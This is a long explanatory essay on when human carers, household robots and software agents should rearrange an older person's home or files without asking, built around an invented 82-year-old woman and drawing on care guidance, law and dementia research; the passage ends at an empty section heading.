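# When a Helpful Assistant Should Rearrange a Person's Environment Without Asking

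## What it means to rearrange someone's surroundings unasked

Anyone who helps another person at home will eventually notice something they could improve but haven't been asked to touch. Carers and visiting relatives have long had to decide whether to make the change, ask first, or leave things as they are. Household robots and AI programs that manage files and email now raise the same question.

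Ruth, an invented example, is 82, lives alone and has mild memory trouble. There is a loose rug in her hall, her medicine bottles are on the kitchen counter, and files cover her computer desktop. Without being asked, an assistant could roll up the rug, put the bottles in a cupboard and sort the files into folders. Each change would look like an improvement.

### What counts as an unrequested change

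An arrangement is how a person's things are placed and ordered, in a home or on a device. An unrequested change is a change to someone's arrangement that they neither asked for nor approved beforehand. If Ruth comes home, finds the rug gone and is delighted, the change was still unrequested because she approved of it only afterward.

Much housework falls outside the definition because it leaves things where they were. An aide who lifts the bottles, wipes the counter and sets them down again has changed nothing that Ruth cares about. Milne Publishing's *Care of the Home and Personal Belongings*, a textbook chapter for home health aides, teaches them to put a patient's belongings back where they were if a task requires moving them.

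A requested task is also different, though the border is blurry. "Tidy the kitchen" leaves much more to interpret than "Put the hall rug in the spare room." *Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes* (2026), a robotics paper, separates explicit requests from implicit ones, in which a person indicates a goal without fully specifying the action. An assistant who hears "tidy the kitchen" and moves the medicine bottles knows that Ruth wants the kitchen tidied but is only guessing that she wants the bottles moved. The care company Home Instead tells its carers to handle only the belongings connected to the agreed task. Similarly, under the German Civil Code's *Title 12. Mandate, contract for the management of the affairs of another*, someone who has agreed to do a job and wants to depart from the instructions must first give notice and wait for a decision, unless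 the delay would be dangerous.

A person can also give standing permission, which is advance approval for a kind of change, so that the assistant need not ask each time. Ruth might tell her carer to move anything she has left on the stairs, or tell a program to file every bank statement. The difficulty is deciding which cases the permission covers. Permission to file bank statements probably doesn't cover a letter from the bank about suspected fraud, since Ruth would want to see it.

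A suggestion alone doesn't change a person's surroundings. Asking Ruth "That rug slides, shall I tape it down?" takes a moment of her attention and leaves the rug where it is. But some suggestions come with a deadline, such as "I'll sort these files tonight unless you tell me not to." If Ruth never reads that message, she hasn't approved the sorting, so it is still an unrequested change even though the assistant gave notice.

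An emergency act, such as pulling a burning tea towel off the stove, also lacks Ruth's approval, but waiting for it would be dangerous. The German Civil Code's *Title 13. Agency without specific authorisation* makes this distinction in its rules for people who manage someone else's affairs without instructions. A volunteer must act as the other person's interests require, in view of that person's real or presumed wishes. The volunteer must also notify the person as soon as feasible and, if postponement carries no danger, wait for the person's decision. Someone who steps in against the person's wishes, and should have realised it, owes compensation for the resulting damage even if they were otherwise careful. But a volunteer who was trying to ward off danger is liable only for deliberate intent and gross negligence.

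The duties apply to people, so a robot cannot owe them, but they still express the ordinary intuition well. They also make it hard to justify treating the rug as an emergency. A loose rug is a real hazard, but if it has been in the hall for years, it can usually stay there for the two minutes it takes to ask.

Engineers use the broader term "proactive assistance" for help that an assistant starts on its own initiative. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) describes it as inferring when help may be useful and acting "in advance of explicit commands." It includes many actions that move nothing, such as reminding Ruth to drink some water. Unrequested changes are the kind of proactive assistance that leaves her things different from how she left them.

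### Three kinds of assistant

A home-care worker, or carer, is paid to help a person with daily life in their own home. Of the assistants Ruth might have, a carer sees the most. They can see the whole hall, watch Ruth step over the rug, notice her expression when somebody mentions it, and ask her about it. But a visit may last an hour, and the carer doesn't see the rest of the day. The carer can undo a change fairly easily if they remember where everything stood.

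Written guidance for home carers firmly discourages rearranging a client's home unasked. Milne Publishing's chapter tells aides that the patient's preferences are "always correct" and that they should not rearrange belongings or furniture on their own initiative. Home Instead lists reorganizing because another arrangement seems "better" among the habits to avoid. The Good Care Group, which provides live-in carers, acknowledges that carers do rearrange clients' homes, sometimes as a legitimate part of a risk assessment, but more often to make their own work easier. The company wants carers to consult the client or the family even about small safety measures, such as taping down rugs.

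An assistive robot helps a person with daily tasks through physical work, reminders or conversation. The physical work is recent. In August 2026, CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* described a San Francisco pilot, open to 1,000 households, in which Tau Robotics hires out humanoid robots for $30 an hour to vacuum, clean kitchen counters and take out the trash. Experts expected wider adoption to take years. But Ruth keeps her medicine on a kitchen counter, so anyone selling such a service already has to consider when a robot should move things without asking.

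A robot has only the information its sensors pick up and whatever its makers let it store. It may identify a medicine bottle correctly but have no information about why the bottle is there. Homes make this harder because they are cluttered, unpredictable places, where automation had previously struggled (Frandino, 2026, *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, Reuters). A robot could keep an exact record of where every bottle stood, which is more than most carers could manage, but the record would not bring back anything the robot had thrown away.

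A software agent is an AI program that acts on files, mail, accounts or settings for a user. It can read the name, date and contents of every file on Ruth's desktop, but it can't see Ruth or the note she has stuck to the monitor. A carer who starts to rearrange the kitchen gives Ruth time to object, while an agent can move several hundred files before she has sat down. If the agent logs each move, it can reverse them all just as quickly, but it can't undo a sent email as easily.

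The assistants also differ in who is accountable for them. A home-care worker normally has a supervisor and an employer, and the employer has a duty of care, the obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Mondaq's *Dignity of risk vs negligence*, an article on Australian aged care, notes that providers almost always owe their clients protection from reasonably foreseeable harm.

European law on liability for AI agents is still changing. *Agents IA* (2026), an article in the French AI publication ActuIA, reports that an EU directive makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable without proof of fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. It also reports that the American bank JPMorgan leaves losses from its own AI agent with the customer. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Five days before the deadline, Januschewsky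 (2026) pointed out in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had yet to bring its bill to parliament. The EU has also withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who wants new rules.

If a defective robot dropped something on Ruth's foot, she would have a fairly clear route to compensation. But if an agent files a tax letter where she cannot find it and she pays a penalty for missing the deadline, she may well have to bear the loss herself.

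### Two ways to get it wrong

An assistant can change something that it should have left alone, or leave something that it should have changed.

If the change is wrong, Ruth at least has to put things back. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) grade robots by how much they must work out for themselves. They measure a robot's worth by comparing what happens when it is present with what would have happened without it, counting the value of the goals the person achieves and subtracting any added burden. An incorrect action that forces someone to undo or redo work therefore counts against the robot.

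The harm to Ruth can be greater than that. If the bottles are not on the counter, she may miss a dose. She may also conclude that she moved them herself and forgot, because she can't easily tell whether someone quietly rearranged the kitchen or her memory is getting worse. Repeated episodes could weaken her sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results.

Rearranging someone's surroundings unasked also raises the moral objection that it is paternalistic. Paternalism means acting for someone's benefit without their consent or against their will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* proposes three conditions. The act interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and the only motive is a belief that the act will do the person good. Putting Ruth's bottles in a cupboard for her own safety plainly meets the conditions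 about consent and motive, but whether it interferes with her autonomy is more debatable. The entry treats that condition as the trickiest and gives a similar example, in which a wife hides her sleeping pills so that her potentially suicidal husband cannot take them. It leaves open whether she has limited his liberty. It does distinguish acting without consent from acting against it, since the person may not know that anything is happening. The assistant would therefore still be acting without Ruth's consent if it waited until she was asleep.

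When the assistant wrongly leaves something alone, Ruth suffers again, and possibly more, because she slips on the rug. This time, other people may be affected too. Her family may have to look after her, and the care company may have to explain why its worker walked past the rug every day and never mentioned it. This probably makes the two errors feel very different from inside an organisation, since a fall produces an incident report, but nobody records an afternoon that Ruth spends looking for her tablets, and she may never mention it to anyone.

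By contrast, Patel and Chernova's measure does not penalize inaction. A robot that never moves brings no benefit and causes no loss, so it scores zero, the same as having no robot at all. That baseline is reasonable for an appliance but would be a poor one for a carer, who still has a duty of care when doing nothing is easier.

Leaving a hazard in place is not always an error. The principle of dignity of risk holds that treating people with dignity includes leaving them free to take reasonable risks. The Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission, Australia's regulator, expects providers to make sure people understand their risks, help manage those risks, and respect the decision. If Ruth knows that the rug slides and wants it anyway, leaving it there may be correct.

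Ruth's memory trouble does not settle the matter by itself. Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it must be made, so she may be able to decide about the rug but not about her tax return. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* forbids inferring a lack of capacity merely from someone's age or appearance.

### Features of a change that affect the decision

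The same few properties determine how risky it is to roll up the rug, shelve the bottles or sort the files unasked, though these physical acts have little in common.

One is reversibility. A change is reversible if the person can fully undo it, with little effort, once they notice it. Assistants can easily forget that Ruth is the one who must be able to undo it. A carer can take a rolled-up rug out of a closet in seconds, but it may be too heavy for Ruth, who is 82. An agent can restore the old desktop with a single command, but that helps Ruth only if she knows the command exists.

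The definition also depends on whether Ruth notices the change. She will see the bare hall floor as soon as she walks in, but she may not miss a file moved from the desktop into a folder until she needs it, and by then she may have no idea who moved it or when. A change that is hard to notice is often a serious one, because Ruth cannot object to something she has not seen.

A private home can also be somebody's workplace, which complicates the question of whose space it is. Interior Health's *Make your home safe for care workers*, a leaflet from a Canadian health authority, asks clients to remove area rugs that could cause slips or trips, keep hallways clear, and leave room for workers to walk around three sides of the bed. Ruth's carer therefore has a personal stake in the hall rug and every right to bring it up. But the leaflet addresses its request to the client and doesn't authorise the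 worker to remove the rug. Spaces on a computer can also be shared. If Ruth and her daughter jointly keep a folder of family photographs, Ruth's approval alone may not be enough to reorganise it.

The stakes include both the harm that rearranging could prevent and the harm it could cause. Moving the rug might prevent a broken hip, but it would change a familiar hall. The bottles are harder to judge, because putting them in a cupboard might prevent one medication mistake and cause another. Most of the files hardly matter, but a few matter a great deal, and an assistant may not be able to tell which.

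Finally, it matters whether the person can answer in time. Ruth usually can. She is in the next room or will be at her computer after breakfast, and the rug, the bottles and the files can all wait until then. Answering does take some effort. A separate question about each of three hundred files would be worse than the mess, and Patel and Chernova argue that proactive assistants are appealing partly because they spare people the mental work of delegating. But Ruth could answer one question about the whole desktop faster than she could find a single file that had moved.

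## Finding out what a household arrangement is for

Suppose Ruth keeps her medicine bottles on the counter beside the kettle and takes her tablets with her first cup of tea. After each tablet, she slides its bottle from the left of the kettle to the right. Seeing the bottles reminds her to take her medicine, and their position shows her whether she already has. A carer on a first visit would probably assume that she hadn't got round to putting them away, but moving them to a cupboard would take away both the reminder and the record.

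An assistant that doesn't know about this habit will see what Ruth gains from a clear counter but not what she loses. So it needs to find out what an arrangement does for its owner before deciding whether another would be better.

### Why people put things where they do

In *The Intelligent Use of Space*, the cognitive scientist Kirsh (1995) argues that people constantly arrange the things around them to make their tasks easier, whether or not they realise it. Kirsh drew on videos of people cooking, packing and assembling things, on observations in supermarkets, workshops and playrooms, and on experiments with the computer game Tetris.

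One of the simplest examples is a roll of film that Kirsh leaves by the door as a reminder to get it developed. It is noticeable because it doesn't belong there, and Kirsh will pass it on the way out. An assistant that put the film away with the camera would make the hall neater, but the film would stay undeveloped. Tidying is especially likely to remove reminders like this because they work by being out of place.

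An object's position can also record how much of a job is done. Washed and unwashed tomatoes are hard to tell apart, so cooks put them in separate groups. If somebody mixed the two groups, the cook would no longer know which tomatoes to wash. The short-order cooks whom Kirsh observed left a knife or fork beside the ingredient they would use next, as if to mark their place. The positions of Ruth's bottles are the same sort of record. If a carer lifts the bottles to wipe the counter and sets them all down on the left, most people would say she has put them back, but Ruth may now take a second dose.

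Some arrangements exist to make things harder. Kirsh mentions dieters who keep certain foods in the pantry instead of the fridge to avoid snacking, and engineers who leave rags on hot pipes as a warning. If Ruth keeps her biscuits on a high shelf so that she eats fewer of them, an assistant that moves them within reach to help her has spoiled her plan.

Even clutter can be useful. Carpenters tidy up as they work, but not completely, because a scrap of wood may help protect a surface from a clamp. But Kirsh doesn't defend every mess, because the more scraps a carpenter keeps, the harder it is to spot the useful one.

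Kirsh distinguishes physical help from help with thinking by imagining an oracle, a device that instantly gives the right answer to any question it can settle. If an arrangement would be pointless with an oracle in the room, it only helps the person think. Ruth's kettle stands near the sink, which saves her from carrying water across the kitchen, and an oracle couldn't carry the water for her. But she would have no reason to slide her bottles past the kettle if she could ask the oracle whether she had taken her tablets.

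An assistant can usually see the physical benefits of an arrangement, such as keeping a heavy pan on a low shelf. It may not recognise how an arrangement helps the owner think, because that depends on what the owner knows. Kirsh compares this to chess, where an expert remembers far more of a position from a single glance than a beginner does after many. Ruth is likewise the expert in her own kitchen, even if her carer is well trained.

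For the same reason, a logical new order may not help Ruth. Kirsh cites an experiment in which people were surprisingly poor at remembering where icons were on a screen. They complained that the positions were arbitrary, and they remembered much better when the positions followed a system that made sense to them. An alphabetical medicine cupboard might seem obvious to the assistant but arbitrary to Ruth, who thinks of her tablets as the white one, the heart one and the one that tastes horrible.

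Kirsh's examples are limited as evidence about Ruth. They mostly come from people who were expert, or nearly so, at what they were doing, and Kirsh thought the mental effort these people saved could not be meaningfully measured. The examples also don't show how much of what sits on an ordinary kitchen counter serves a purpose. Some of what is on Ruth's is probably there because she put it down and forgot about it, and a forgotten jar can look exactly like a deliberate reminder.

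### Homes that support a failing memory

Someone whose memory is getting worse may rely more on their surroundings. Oregon State University Extension's *Helping memory-impaired elders*, a guide for caregivers, describes a man called Joe who knew for several years that he was having memory problems. He wrote himself notes of names, telephone numbers and things he had to do. He sometimes became annoyed when other people tried to help by reminding him, presumably because the notes let him manage by himself and a reminder showed him that others had noticed his problems.

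In *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), the philosopher Andy Clark describes people with Alzheimer's disease in St. Louis who lived alone, although their scores on standard tests suggested that they shouldn't have been able to. Carolyn Baum, an occupational therapist, went to see how they managed. They had labelled doors, written names on family photographs and set aside a place for messages about what to do and when. They also kept important things, such as pans and chequebooks, in plain view.

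A conscientious housekeeper would want to put the pans and the chequebook away. Clark's example suggests that objects left in view may be there to help someone remember them. Ruth may keep her bottles out because she has learned that she forgets whatever she can't see. The example doesn't prove that the residents would have failed to cope if their things had been put away, since nobody tested this.

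Tests away from home can also make people seem less capable than they are. Drayson and Clark discuss ideomotor apraxia, a difficulty with gestures and skilled movements, in *Cognitive disability and embodied, extended minds*. Clinicians commonly test for it by asking patients to mime an action such as brushing their teeth. Many patients who fail have no trouble at home with a real toothbrush in their hand. An assistant that knew only Ruth's memory score might underestimate how well her current kitchen works for her.

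Clark and the philosopher David Chalmers make a much bolder claim, known as the extended mind thesis, that objects outside the body can be part of a person's mind. In their thought experiment, retold by Drayson and Clark, Inga and Otto both want to visit a museum in New York. Inga remembers the address. Otto, who has mild Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in the notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga, so we should say that Otto knew the address before he opened the notebook. They say we should call a process outside the head part of thinking if we would call it that when it happened inside.

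If they are right, throwing away Otto's notebook destroys part of his mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly thought that taking people with dementia out of their homes could be as devastating as brain surgery.

An assistant doesn't have to settle this debate before it touches Ruth's counter. Carter (2025), in *Relational equality for extended minds*, separates the claim that people rely on things around them to help them think, which Carter calls "virtually irrefutable," from the claim that some of those things are literally parts of their minds, which remains controversial. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that attaching something to a thinking person doesn't make it part of the thinking. For an object to count as part of someone's mind, Clark requires that the person use it reliably, more or less automatically trust the information in it, and be able to get at that information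 whenever they need it. Otto's notebook goes everywhere with him, but Ruth's bottles stay in the kitchen when she goes out, so they may not qualify.

The modest claim is enough to give Ruth an interest in where her bottles stand. Carter argues that everyone has an interest in surroundings that support their thinking, as long as that thinking serves something they value. Carter's life got worse when a smartwatch that gave reminders broke, but hardly changed when the social network Bebo closed, although the closure made old posts harder to remember. By this standard, more help with remembering isn't always better. A locked dispenser that released Ruth's tablets on schedule might be more accurate than her bottles. But if she values looking after her own medicine, the dispenser would take that away, and somebody should at least ask her which she would rather have.

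Familiar clutter isn't always good for a person with dementia. Medical Xpress (2011) reported that many people with Alzheimer's disease can't tune out distractions and feel bombarded by sights and sounds. A clearer counter might help them. But the same article advised caregivers to organise a shelf with the person rather than for them. People who lose their belongings and their usual chores can spend hours with nothing to do. The article offers advice rather than experimental results, but the advice suits Ruth's case well. If she sorts the counter with her carer, she can say what each thing is for as she picks it up, and she will know where it went.

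### Getting about and feeling at home

A person with low vision crosses a familiar room partly from memory. She may know that the armchair is three steps from the door and that her hand will meet the table just after it. If a carer shifts the armchair to open up the room, she loses a landmark and may walk into the chair. Small changes can be as bad as large ones, because she won't expect a chair half a metre from its usual place. If something must move, someone needs to tell her before she next crosses the room, and she may want to walk the new route with somebody beside her.

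People who are unsteady also use furniture as handholds. Suppose Ruth's hall has a small table just past the rug. It looks like a hazard because it narrows the passage, but she may rest her hand on it every time she turns toward the kitchen. If she does, removing it would make her less steady. *The Seven Selves of Dementia* suggests that long familiarity with a home's objects and layout may also help people with dementia carry out actions.

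People keep some things where they are because of what those things mean to them. For *Harmonising artistic designs with private and collective notions of home* (2025), Dahlin-Ivanoff, Wikström and colleagues held four discussion groups with eleven residents, aged 83 to 90, of a Swedish care home for people with dementia. The residents said the pictures and ornaments in their rooms showed who they were and what lives they had led. One man, whom the researchers call Tage, had kept a little troll he made in kindergarten. It stood by his bed, and every night he patted its head and said good night to it.

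A carer who thought the troll deserved a better place might move it to a shelf by the window, where visitors could admire it. Tage would still own it and could still see it, but its old place was meant to let him reach it from his bed, and he could not reach it on the shelf.

The study was small and included only residents whom staff judged able to give informed consent, and the researchers asked specifically about art. Still, other work supports a similar conclusion. *Everyday material engagement* (2019), an ethnographic study of people with Alzheimer's disease in an American long-term care facility, lists losing possessions on moving into care as one of the threats to a person's sense of self.

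Order can also be comforting in itself. In Places Journal's *Concealment and Compassion*, a writer whose mother has Alzheimer's disease notices that she now concentrates on small, contained spaces whose contents she can map and keep an eye on. If Ruth had a drawer like that, an assistant could harm her by reorganizing it, even if she never needed anything inside.

### What researchers saw in clients' homes

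*Supporting independence at home for people living with dementia* (Leverton, Burton and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct evidence about how home-care workers treat these arrangements. To learn how home-care workers help or hinder their clients' independence, the researchers spent 100 hours observing 16 workers with 17 clients who had dementia, across six agencies in England. They also interviewed 82 people: 11 people with dementia; 22 family carers; 30 home-care workers, managers and support staff; and 19 health and social care professionals. The home itself became one of the study's main themes.

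Beatrice was 96 and lived alone with round-the-clock care. One of her workers had gone on holiday and left a bicycle in her hall, where it was in the way. Beatrice noticed it several times and asked for someone to remove it, but it was still there when the researchers visited. The bicycle clearly didn't improve her home, but the case is useful because her objection was so clear and had so little effect. She was one of the clients who couldn't give their own consent to take part in the study, yet she could still see the bicycle in her hall and say she didn't want it there.

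Betty's case is harder. Her bedroom was now downstairs, and her worker, Angela, had to remind her. Betty took it in good humour but compared herself to a dog locked out of its room. Angela, left to enforce the move, explained that Betty's cousin had asked for it to keep her safe. Avoiding the stairs may well have been sensible. But Betty had the capacity to consent to the study, and the published field note gives her cousin's reason for the move without recording any decision by Betty.

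Another client, Bernice, barricaded her front door with a chair at night, presumably because it made her feel safer. The chair could delay her escape from a fire or stop a carer from getting in, so a safety-minded visitor would want to move it. But that would leave her with whatever worry had led her to put it there. A visitor who had asked about the chair could suggest a better lock that her carers could still open.

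An adaptation that looks good can also go badly. Brian and his wife had moved to a more accessible home with a wet room and rails, which would have scored better on a checklist than their old bathroom. But Brian found the room claustrophobic, and his wife and the home-care worker often struggled to get him into it.

The carers also had their own arrangements. Benita's dining table held a folder of bills for her family and notes for other workers. Her worker, Annie, apologised to the researcher for how messy it looked. But the table worked well as a message centre, and an outsider who cleared it would have cut several people off from information they needed.

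Leverton and colleagues concluded that care should be "home-centred" as well as person-centred. They meant that workers should treat the home as an extension of the client's self, change it as little as possible and think carefully about the effects of any change. They didn't oppose all changes. Adaptations often made a home less personal but let the client go on living there, which most clients wanted.

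These observations can't show how often carers rearrange things or how much harm it does. The researchers watched only daytime visits, and the regulator had rated most of the agencies "Good". Managers helped choose which workers to observe, and the workers knew someone was watching them. All of this probably made the care look better than average, which makes the bicycle example more significant.

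### What carers learn about a client's things

Under the guidance described earlier, carers should not rearrange a client's home unasked. Official standards are more general. The code of conduct for adult social care workers in England, published by Skills for Care and Skills for Health in 2013, requires workers to obtain valid consent before providing care and to respect a capable person's refusal. Applying this to moving furniture is reasonable, though a worker who thinks of "care" as washing and dressing might not do so.

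Recognising what an arrangement is for takes some understanding of dementia. A rule against rearranging doesn't provide that understanding, and training often doesn't either. *‘You can’t just put somebody in a situation with no armour’* (Leverton, Burton and colleagues, 2021), a second paper from the same research project, reports that a third of English home-care workers had received no dementia training. The Care Certificate, a basic induction programme introduced in England in 2015, contains very little about dementia, and employers don't have to offer it.

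The limits of the job are also unclear. Workers in the study acted as health assistants, companions and home helps, sometimes during the same visit, and different people expected different things of them. Angela had cared for Betty for more than two years and had taken on extra responsibilities at the family's request. The family later dismissed her for becoming too involved in Betty's home. A carer who hears of such a case may decide it is safest to touch nothing and mention nothing, which protects the carer but means nobody tells Ruth that her rug has started to slide.

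### Noticing a need and finding out whether it is real

In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), the political theorist Joan Tronto divides good care into four elements. Attentiveness means noticing that someone has a need. Responsibility means accepting that you should do something about it. Competence means doing it well, since good intentions don't help a person whose carer gets it wrong. Responsiveness means paying attention to how the person receives the care and how vulnerable they are to the carer.

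An assistant that puts Ruth's bottles in a cupboard has noticed a mess but missed her need to take the right tablets at the right time. It may think it has done well on the first two because it noticed the counter and acted. But attentiveness in Tronto's sense requires carers to set aside their own concerns long enough to see the other person's, and a carer who likes clear counters will find this difficult.

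The carer's responsibility depends partly on who else is involved. If Ruth's daughter fills the bottles every Sunday, or a nurse told Ruth to keep them in view, the carer may need to raise a concern with one of them rather than solve the problem alone.

Part of a carer's competence is understanding an arrangement well enough to replace it. Ruth's system has an obvious weakness, because if the telephone rings just after she swallows a tablet, she may forget to slide the bottle across. A carer who understands the system can offer her something that does the same job more reliably, such as a box with a compartment for each day, kept in the same place beside the kettle. A carer who sees only clutter will offer her a cupboard, which doesn't do that job.

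Responsiveness is the element well-meaning helpers most easily skip. Tronto warns against simply imagining ourselves in the other person's position, because we tend to bring our own preferences along. A 35-year-old carer who imagines living in Ruth's kitchen may picture it with their own memory and eyesight. It is better to watch how Ruth manages and listen to her.

Leverton and colleagues saw how much this can matter when two workers helped a client called Beth wash. One told Beth that they were going to wash her face, and began. Beth asked what the worker was doing, said that she was used to washing herself, and started to cry. The other worker asked Beth whether she would like to try it herself and guided her one step at a time. Beth washed most of her upper body. Both workers had noticed that Beth needed help, but the second had also noticed what she could still do. Someone sorting a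 person's shelf can likewise do it for them or help them do it themselves.

### The case for getting on with it

Home-care workers have good reasons to resist a rule against ever touching anything, because Ruth's home is also where they work. *Risks to home care workers* (2006), Brian Taylor and Michelle Donnelly's study of health and social care professionals in Northern Ireland, describes hazards ranging from poor access, bad hygiene and heavy lifting to aggressive behaviour, animals and unsafe equipment. Leverton and colleagues watched one worker struggle to push a hoist across a carpet. She hit a table, jolting the client in the hoist. Another worker felt unsteady on a client's steep stairs.

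A carer therefore doesn't have to accept every arrangement just because it means something to the client. If the table makes the hoist dangerous, the carer can't go on using the hoist beside it. But Ruth can still decide how to make the workplace safe. She might prefer to have the table moved before each visit and put back afterward, or to keep it where it is and replace the carpet with something smoother. Residents in the Swedish care home accepted that they couldn't arrange their rooms quite as freely as before, because staff had to be able to clean and provide care, but they wanted a compromise. One of them, Harry, said that staff shouldn't simply say no because they were in charge.

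Research on household work raises a different objection, which is that asking people what they want also makes work for them. For *The Cognitive Dimension of Household Labor* (2019), the sociologist Allison Daminger interviewed both partners in 35 American couples about the thinking involved in running a home. She identified four parts to it: anticipating a need, identifying ways to meet it, deciding among them, and monitoring the result. Women did more of this work overall, particularly the anticipating and monitoring. A partner who says "just tell me what to do" may be willing to work, but leaves somebody else to notice what needs doing.

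Paid helpers can create the same burden. *Nanny Families* (2019), by Sara Eldén and Terese Anving, examines nannies, au pairs and the families who employ them in Sweden. In such households, a good helper sees what needs doing and does it without waiting for instructions. Parents who have to plan every task for a nanny get less relief than they hoped for. Ruth might feel the same about a carer who asks her where to put each teaspoon.

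This is a strong objection to asking about everything, but a weaker defence of rearranging things. The nannies and couples in these studies shared a household's routines and had many chances to learn them. A carer who visits for an hour, or a robot that arrived last week, hasn't learned Ruth's routines yet. Also, much of the work people want a helper to notice, such as emptying a full bin or replacing the milk when it runs out, doesn't change their arrangements.

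Daminger's four parts also suggest a way to spare Ruth effort without taking the decision from her. The carer can anticipate the problem, think of two sensible solutions and check later whether the chosen one worked, so that Ruth only has to choose. The carer might ask, "Your tablets are getting splashed by the kettle. Would you like a tray under them, or shall we move them along a bit?" Answering that takes Ruth a few seconds and is far less work than answering "What do you want me to do about the counter?" It also gives her a chance to explain why the bottles can't move.

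### How to find out what an object's place is for

The carer should watch how Ruth uses an arrangement before asking her about it, because people often can't explain their own arrangements. If Kirsh is right that we organise our surroundings without always realising it, Ruth may honestly say "I don't know, it's always been there" about something she relies on every day, so the carer shouldn't take that answer as permission to move it.

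Watching a whole routine helps more than looking at the counter between routines. A carer who is there while Ruth makes her tea sees her pick up the first bottle and move it to the other side of the kettle, but one who arrives after breakfast sees only bottles on the right. Ruth's actions just before and after touching an object usually reveal more than the object does, and so do the things next to it. For example, a pair of glasses beside the telephone is probably there for reading the numbers.

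Accidents can also be informative. If somebody moves the hall table to vacuum and Ruth has pushed it back by the next visit, its position matters to her. If she reaches for it and finds nothing there, the carer has learned why and should put it back at once. Labels, worn patches and marks on the floor are also clues. An object placed at an odd angle, or alone in a clear space, deserves more caution than one in a heap.

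A robot could do some of this more patiently than a person. It could record over several weeks that someone moves the bottles across the counter every morning, and infer that they are part of a routine. But an object that rarely moves can still be important. A torch that Ruth keeps by her bed for power cuts may not move for a year. Tage's troll probably didn't move much either, and a camera that ran only in the daytime would have missed what he did with it at night.

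When the carer does ask, the wording makes a difference. "Do you mind if I put these away?" invites a polite yes and reveals nothing about the bottles. These questions are more likely to uncover a purpose:

- "Can you show me how you do your tablets in the morning?"
- "Did you put this here, or did somebody else?"
- "If I moved this, what would you miss?"
- "Is there anything in this room that nobody should ever move?"

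Asking to be shown something is often the most useful, since Ruth may find it easier to do her routine than to describe it. Asking who put an object there can reveal that the carer also needs to talk to a nurse or a daughter. The last question takes a minute on a first visit and could prevent a lot of trouble later.

It is kinder not to ask Ruth whether she keeps something out because she forgets. In the Oregon guide, Joe got lost on his way home from the shop and told his worried wife that he had run into an old friend. Someone hiding memory trouble may also hide what a reminder is for, and give a reason that makes it sound unimportant. If Ruth says "I like having it there", that might be the whole truth or just all she wants to say, but either way she has told the carer that she wants the object to stay.

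The carer should record what they learn where the next carer will find it. Ruth can decide how much to share, but one line in her care notes would be enough to stop even the most conscientious cleaner from disrupting her system. It could say that she still has to take the bottles to the left of the kettle and has already taken those to the right.

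## Hazards, and the right to live with them

Suppose Ruth's hall rug slides, and her carer asks her about it. Ruth says that she and her late husband bought it on holiday, that it keeps her feet warm, and that she likes seeing it when she comes home. The carer now knows what Ruth would lose without the rug. Whether anyone may take it away anyway depends on how dangerous it is and who gets to decide.

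### Where dignity of risk comes from

Bengt Nirje once said that "to be allowed to be human means to be allowed to fail." In the late 1960s, he formed a club in Sweden for people with and without intellectual disabilities. The members planned an outing, went on it, and met afterward to discuss it. Those without disabilities were told to let the others make their own decisions, even bad ones.

Robert Perske named the idea in a 1972 essay, also about people with intellectual disabilities. Perske argued that overprotection can look kind but crush people's hopes and strip them of their dignity. Carers had found clever ways to keep risk out of disabled people's lives, and Perske wanted them to work just as hard at finding the right amount to allow. Perske was defending only prudent risks, not letting someone walk into certain disaster.

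Services for older people later took up the principle. TasCOSS's *Duty of Care vs Dignity of Risk*, a guidance sheet for home-support providers in Tasmania, includes a passage from Perske's essay about falling flat and trying again. That argument suits a young man who may learn to read a timetable after catching the wrong bus. It suits Ruth less well, because she could break her hip and is unlikely to learn anything useful from it. The better argument in her case is that she has to live in the house, and she may not want to live there if every risk is removed.

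### The right and the duty in Australian law

Australia has written the principle into law. *Dignity of risk in aged care* (Courtney, Iredale and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier charter that gave clients control over their choices, "including where the choices involve personal risk." A new Statement of Rights replaced that charter on 1 November 2025. Under section 23 of the *Aged Care Act 2024*, people who use government-funded aged care have a right to make decisions about their lives, including their "personal possessions," and to have those decisions respected. They also have a right to "take personal risks," which the Australian Government's public fact sheet, *A new rights-based Aged Care Act* (2025), explains as choosing how you live "even if there is some personal risk." If Ruth lived in Australia, both rights would apply, because her rug would be a personal possession and slipping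 on it would be a personal risk.

These rights are weaker than they sound, because section 24 prevents anyone from enforcing them in court. Ruth could still complain to the Complaints Commissioner. As a condition of registration, certain providers must also show that they understand the rights and have practices for respecting them. The section also allows for cases where providers have to limit a client's rights to protect other people, including care workers.

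But a provider also has a duty of care under section 179, which requires it to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its conduct while delivering services does not harm its clients' health and safety. What is reasonably practicable depends on the likelihood and severity of the harm, what the provider knows or should know about preventing it, and whether suitable means of prevention exist. It also depends on the client's rights, and a note to the section mentions the right to take personal risks. So a provider that respects Ruth's decision about the rug isn't necessarily neglecting its duty, because her right to decide helps determine how far that duty extends.

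The wording also concerns the provider's own conduct. If Ruth slips on her rug at midnight, it would be hard to argue that the company caused the fall. Its position would be worse if a worker had seen the rug slide and never mentioned it, since the Act leaves duties under other laws in place. If a worker takes away the hall table that Ruth leans on and she falls during the visit, the company's role in the fall is much clearer. A provider worried about liability therefore has reason to be wary of moving things as well as of leaving them. But an organisation whose serious failure results in a client's death or serious injury faces a penalty of up to 4,800 penalty units, well over a million Australian dollars, so a manager might understandably still prefer bare floors.

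The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Strengthened Aged Care Quality Standards* (2025) require providers to support clients "to exercise dignity of risk to achieve their goals and maintain independence." In a client's home, providers must also help the client reduce environmental risks relevant to the service. The suggested method is to identify the risks and discuss them, and the options, with the client. Under this approach, an assistant would talk to Ruth about the rug and then help with whatever she chooses.

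### When memory is failing

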